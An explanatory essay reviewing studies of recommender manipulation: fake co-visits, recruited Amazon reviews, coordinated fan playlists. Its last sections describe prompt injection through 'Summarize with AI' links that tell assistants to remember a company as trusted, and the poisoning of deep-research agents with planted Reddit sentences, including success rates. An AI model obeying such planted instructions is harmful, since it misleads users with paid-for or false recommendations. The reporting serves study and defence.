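Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the lists that appear on an item's own page under headings such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Everyone who opens the page sees much the same list. YouTube and Amazon had described building such lists from co-visits, which are occasions when one person visits both items. If items *i* and *j* have $w_{ij}$ co-visits, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ visits in total, their similarity is

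$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

In YouTube's published version, $f$ is the product $w_i w_j$, and in Amazon's it is the square root of that product. The page for item *i* then lists the items most similar to it.

The attacker chooses some "anchor" items and repeatedly opens each one together with the target, creating fake co-visits. Suppose an anchor has 1,000 visits, and the last item on its recommendation list has 5,000 visits, 100 of them shared with the anchor. A target with 100 visits and no co-visits needs three fake co-visits to overtake that item under YouTube's formula, and 16 under Amazon's. Dividing co-visits by popularity favours obscure items, so YouTube left out those with very few views.

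Yang and colleagues picked 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote on each of five services. They spent about a week estimating how each recommender behaved, then three weeks sending fake visits from a single computer. By the end, the average promoted YouTube video appeared in the "Up Next" lists of more than 200 other videos. Demotion also worked but took more fake visits, because several other videos had to overtake the target.

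The other services were harder to manipulate. The average promoted restaurant on Yelp entered the lists of more than 20 others, and the average promoted profile on LinkedIn entered about 15 lists. On eBay, the attack reached fewer lists than on YouTube and failed more often. Amazon showed view-based lists only for products with fewer than about five recent purchases, and switched to purchase-based ones when sales picked up. Yang and colleagues excluded products whose view-based lists disappeared, so their Amazon results cover only slow sellers that kept them.

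This is good evidence of cause and effect, since the researchers chose the targets at random and made the visits themselves. It is weaker evidence of reach. The anchor videos for each YouTube target had more than 600,000 combined views, but they had already received those views, so the figure doesn't measure how often people viewed pages that showed the target.

Only one part of the experiment tested personalised recommendations. Yang and colleagues created 25 YouTube accounts, had them watch and like videos, and then tried to get a target video into each account's top ten recommendations. The more fake co-visits they sent, the more accounts saw the target.

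The results are also old. Google had already described a neural recommender for YouTube by the time the paper appeared, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. They reported the attacks to the companies and suggested showing view counts only as ranges, because attackers use exact counts to calculate how many fake visits each anchor needs. In their simulations, ranges 2,000 views wide cut the attack's effect by about 40%.

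### What fake reviews buy

Fake reviews can raise a product's star rating and fake purchases can change users' recommendations, but either effect can occur without the other. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020), the most direct study of the trade in fake reviews, measured ratings, sales and search positions, but not personalised recommendations.

In one study, research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and over nine months they identified about 1,500 products for which sellers sought reviews. Usually, a customer bought the product, left a five-star review and then got a refund from the seller. Amazon therefore recorded a purchase as well as a rating. A recommender that learns from purchases would learn from these too, though the study did not test this.

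The same researchers summarised what changed in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (2021).

| | While sellers recruited reviewers | After they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | Rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then began to fade after two weeks | Fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars in eight weeks |
| New reviews per week | Nearly doubled | Fell |
| Units sold per week | Rose from about 16 to 20 | Fell |
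| Position in keyword searches | Improved | Changed little for two months |

The improvement in search position, which is the closest of these measures to a recommendation list, lasted longest. But many sellers also cut prices and advertised more during the same weeks, and the reviewers' own purchases counted as sales, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reviews.

He and colleagues estimated the effect of recruited reviews on sales rank by using a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers during the purge or just before it had made the same effort as other sellers but kept few of the reviews. By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that the reviews improved sales rank by about 16%, equivalent to moving from 10,000th place to about 8,400th. This is not the same as a 16% increase in sales. The estimate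 assumes that the purge did not target particular kinds of product, and the researchers' checks supported that assumption.

One-star reviews became more common after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, especially for newer products. Sherry He and colleagues concluded that most of the products were of poor quality, which is evidence against the idea that fake reviews mainly help good new products get noticed.

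Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews posted for the products in the study, compared with 23% for similar products that the researchers had not seen in the groups. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so sellers had usually finished recruiting before Amazon deleted the reviews.

A platform may also have mixed incentives. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) simulated the market and found that fake reviews hurt shoppers, moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately harmed Amazon too. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, the simulations also showed that quietly removing fakes costs the platform more revenue in the short run than any other policy, because the platform loses the inflated sales and shoppers don't learn that the ratings have become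 more trustworthy. The most profitable policy was to convince the public that policing was strict while blocking only enough fakes to make that believable.

### Real fans, same mechanism

Fans who promote a singer can affect a recommender in the same way as fake reviewers paid by sellers, although the fans' opinions are usually sincere. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who agree to add one song to playlists they already own. They tested this offline, using a public version of a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used for its customers. They trained it on a million playlists that Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017.

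If the fans control a share $\alpha$ of the playlists, and $S(\alpha)$ is the share of other playlists for which the recommender then suggests the song, the amplification is

$$\text{Amp}(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}$$

$S$ is a hit ratio that counts playlists instead of users. An amplification of 1 means the song appears in recommendations as often as it does in the training playlists.

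The song's position in the fans' playlists mattered a great deal. For small groups, the best method was to place it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of all tracks in the data appeared only once, so a single playlist could supply all the evidence about what should follow such a track. With 0.025% of the playlists, or about 250, amplification reached 25, meaning the recommender suggested the song for about 0.6% of other playlists. Offline poisoning studies commonly use fake-user budgets of about 0.05% to 1%, so this group was half the size of the smallest of those.

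Larger groups did better by placing the song just before a popular one. A group with 2% of the playlists achieved an amplification of about 10, which puts the song in the suggestions for roughly a fifth of other playlists. A group with 0.02% of the playlists gained nothing by placing the song at random. AlignPoison also relied on what comes just before the target in its fake histories, but it used a popular item there and invented the rest of the history.

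Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that when fans coordinate to promote a song by adding it to their playlists, this need not be adversarial. The fans are real, they add only one song to each playlist, and the recommendations stay about as accurate as before. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the song displaced a relevant suggestion in less than 15% of the cases in which it appeared, and no single artist bore most of the loss. The existing system is not neutral either, since 10% of artists received 80% of its recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) similarly treats coordinated behaviour as a way for users to resist a recommender that suppresses content they value.

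The first objection is that the song is recommended to listeners who did not join the campaign, because the recommender treats a coordinated choice of position as a pattern in people's taste. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use the method for private gain, and that famous artists could use it to get even more exposure. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested two groups pursuing separate goals and found that a group's size mattered more than how varied its members were. If that holds for music, the method would most help artists who already have large followings.

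*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports on two years of observing 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who coordinated millions of other fans. The paper also describes how two platforms responded to fan campaigns. In December 2020, the Chinese social network Weibo moved entertainment into a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities up the main one. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their idols' rankings. Both changes concerned public charts, so they don't show that fans had altered anyone's personalised recommendations.

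Spotify's *All you need to know about artificial streaming* defines a stream as artificial if it does not reflect "genuine user listening intent". Streams that Spotify detects as artificial earn no royalties, don't count towards charts and don't help a song in Spotify's recommendations. In serious cases, Spotify may take the song off its playlists or remove it from the service, and it charges labels and distributors for flagrant cases. It also forbids paying anyone who promises streams or playlist places.

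The Source, a music distributor, warns its clients that well-meant support from fans can still lead to a penalty, because Spotify's detection is based on behaviour and can't determine intent. EmuBands, another distributor, tells artists not to encourage fans to play songs on a loop.

Unpaid fans who add a song to their playlists and then listen normally seem to break neither of Spotify's main rules, even if thousands of them agree on where to put it. A rule based on intent would allow this but still prohibit paid reviews. A rule based on the effect on other people's recommendations would treat fans and paid reviewers alike, and might also prohibit a band from asking its followers to add a new single.

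### Hidden instructions to chatbots

Companies have also tried to influence chatbots. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some had put hidden instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind among links in email traffic, from 31 companies in fields such as health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

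These prompts are meant to plant a false preference in one person's assistant, so any effect should be limited to the people who click. This makes them more like the older attacks that polluted a single user's browsing history than like attacks that use fake accounts.

Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figure for how often an assistant stored the instruction or went on to recommend the company. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft says it filters known prompt patterns in its Copilot assistant and lets users view and delete what Copilot remembers.

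### Planted posts and invented brands

Companies can also put promotional text where chatbots will find it. In June, Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and longevity, had accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of doing this. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects. Their account is evidence of a campaign, but it does not establish that any chatbot's answers changed.

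Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether such posts could work, but did not publish any. They ran three open-source research agents, which search the web many times and write a report, and altered the search results before the agents received them. One sentence added to a Reddit thread recommended Sol Azteca, a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin. An agent then described the restaurant to its user as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

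The attack works because the agents retrieve the same few public pages for different questions on a subject. After as few as 13 words were added to one page, the agents retrieved that page in 57% to 76% of runs. The reports from those runs mentioned the promoted name 38% to 51% of the time. Multiplying the two ranges gives about 22% to 39% of all runs. (The paper's abstract gives the second range as a share of all reports, but the main text makes it conditional on retrieval.) In a separate test on 460 risky questions about supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

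Zhang and colleagues did not attack the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google because doing so would have meant putting false claims on the real web. They also did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a web page that ranked Germain first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, according to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). This shows that one page can change a live answer, but the web had little other information on that question.

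In July 2026, the marketer Deana Burke invented a brand of deodorant, a product with real competitors. Burke gave it a three-page website, which took about an hour to build and used a domain that cost $11.25, and published one article about it. About three weeks later, ChatGPT began to recommend the brand (it-daily, *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*).

It is less clear how far the effect went. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reported that other chatbots also recommended the fake brand. Dataiads, a vendor that advises online shops, wrote that Claude and Gemini never named it. Dataiads also reported that ChatGPT put the brand first in all four answers to two unusual questions, while an established brand stayed dominant on 13 common ones. Four answers are very few, but the pattern makes sense because a new brand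 faces fewer competing pages on an unusual question.

Chatbots' answers also vary without any manipulation. ConsumerAffairs (2026) described a test in which the marketing agency Fractl got AI models to recommend a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. In the same report, about half of the suggested brands changed when researchers asked a question again. A single screenshot of a chatbot recommending a product is therefore weak evidence that someone's edit caused the recommendation. It would be more reliable to ask the same question many times before and after the edit, much as GEO-Bench averaged out the order of its lists.

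Some widely shared tests don't measure recommendations. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. Almost all of them repeated false details from other sites, even though the brand's own website denied them. PPC Land reported one critic's objection that the invented brand had none of the history or outside references that a chatbot could use to check claims about a real one. The test shows how chatbots fill gaps in information about an unknown company, not whether they would recommend it over a known one.

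The available remedies have drawbacks for honest users. The r/Biohackers ban also stops members from starting genuine discussions about peptides. When Zhang and colleagues removed all user-written pages from what the agents could read, they blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Filters that look for unnatural text did not help, because the planted sentences read more smoothly than what people on the forums had written.
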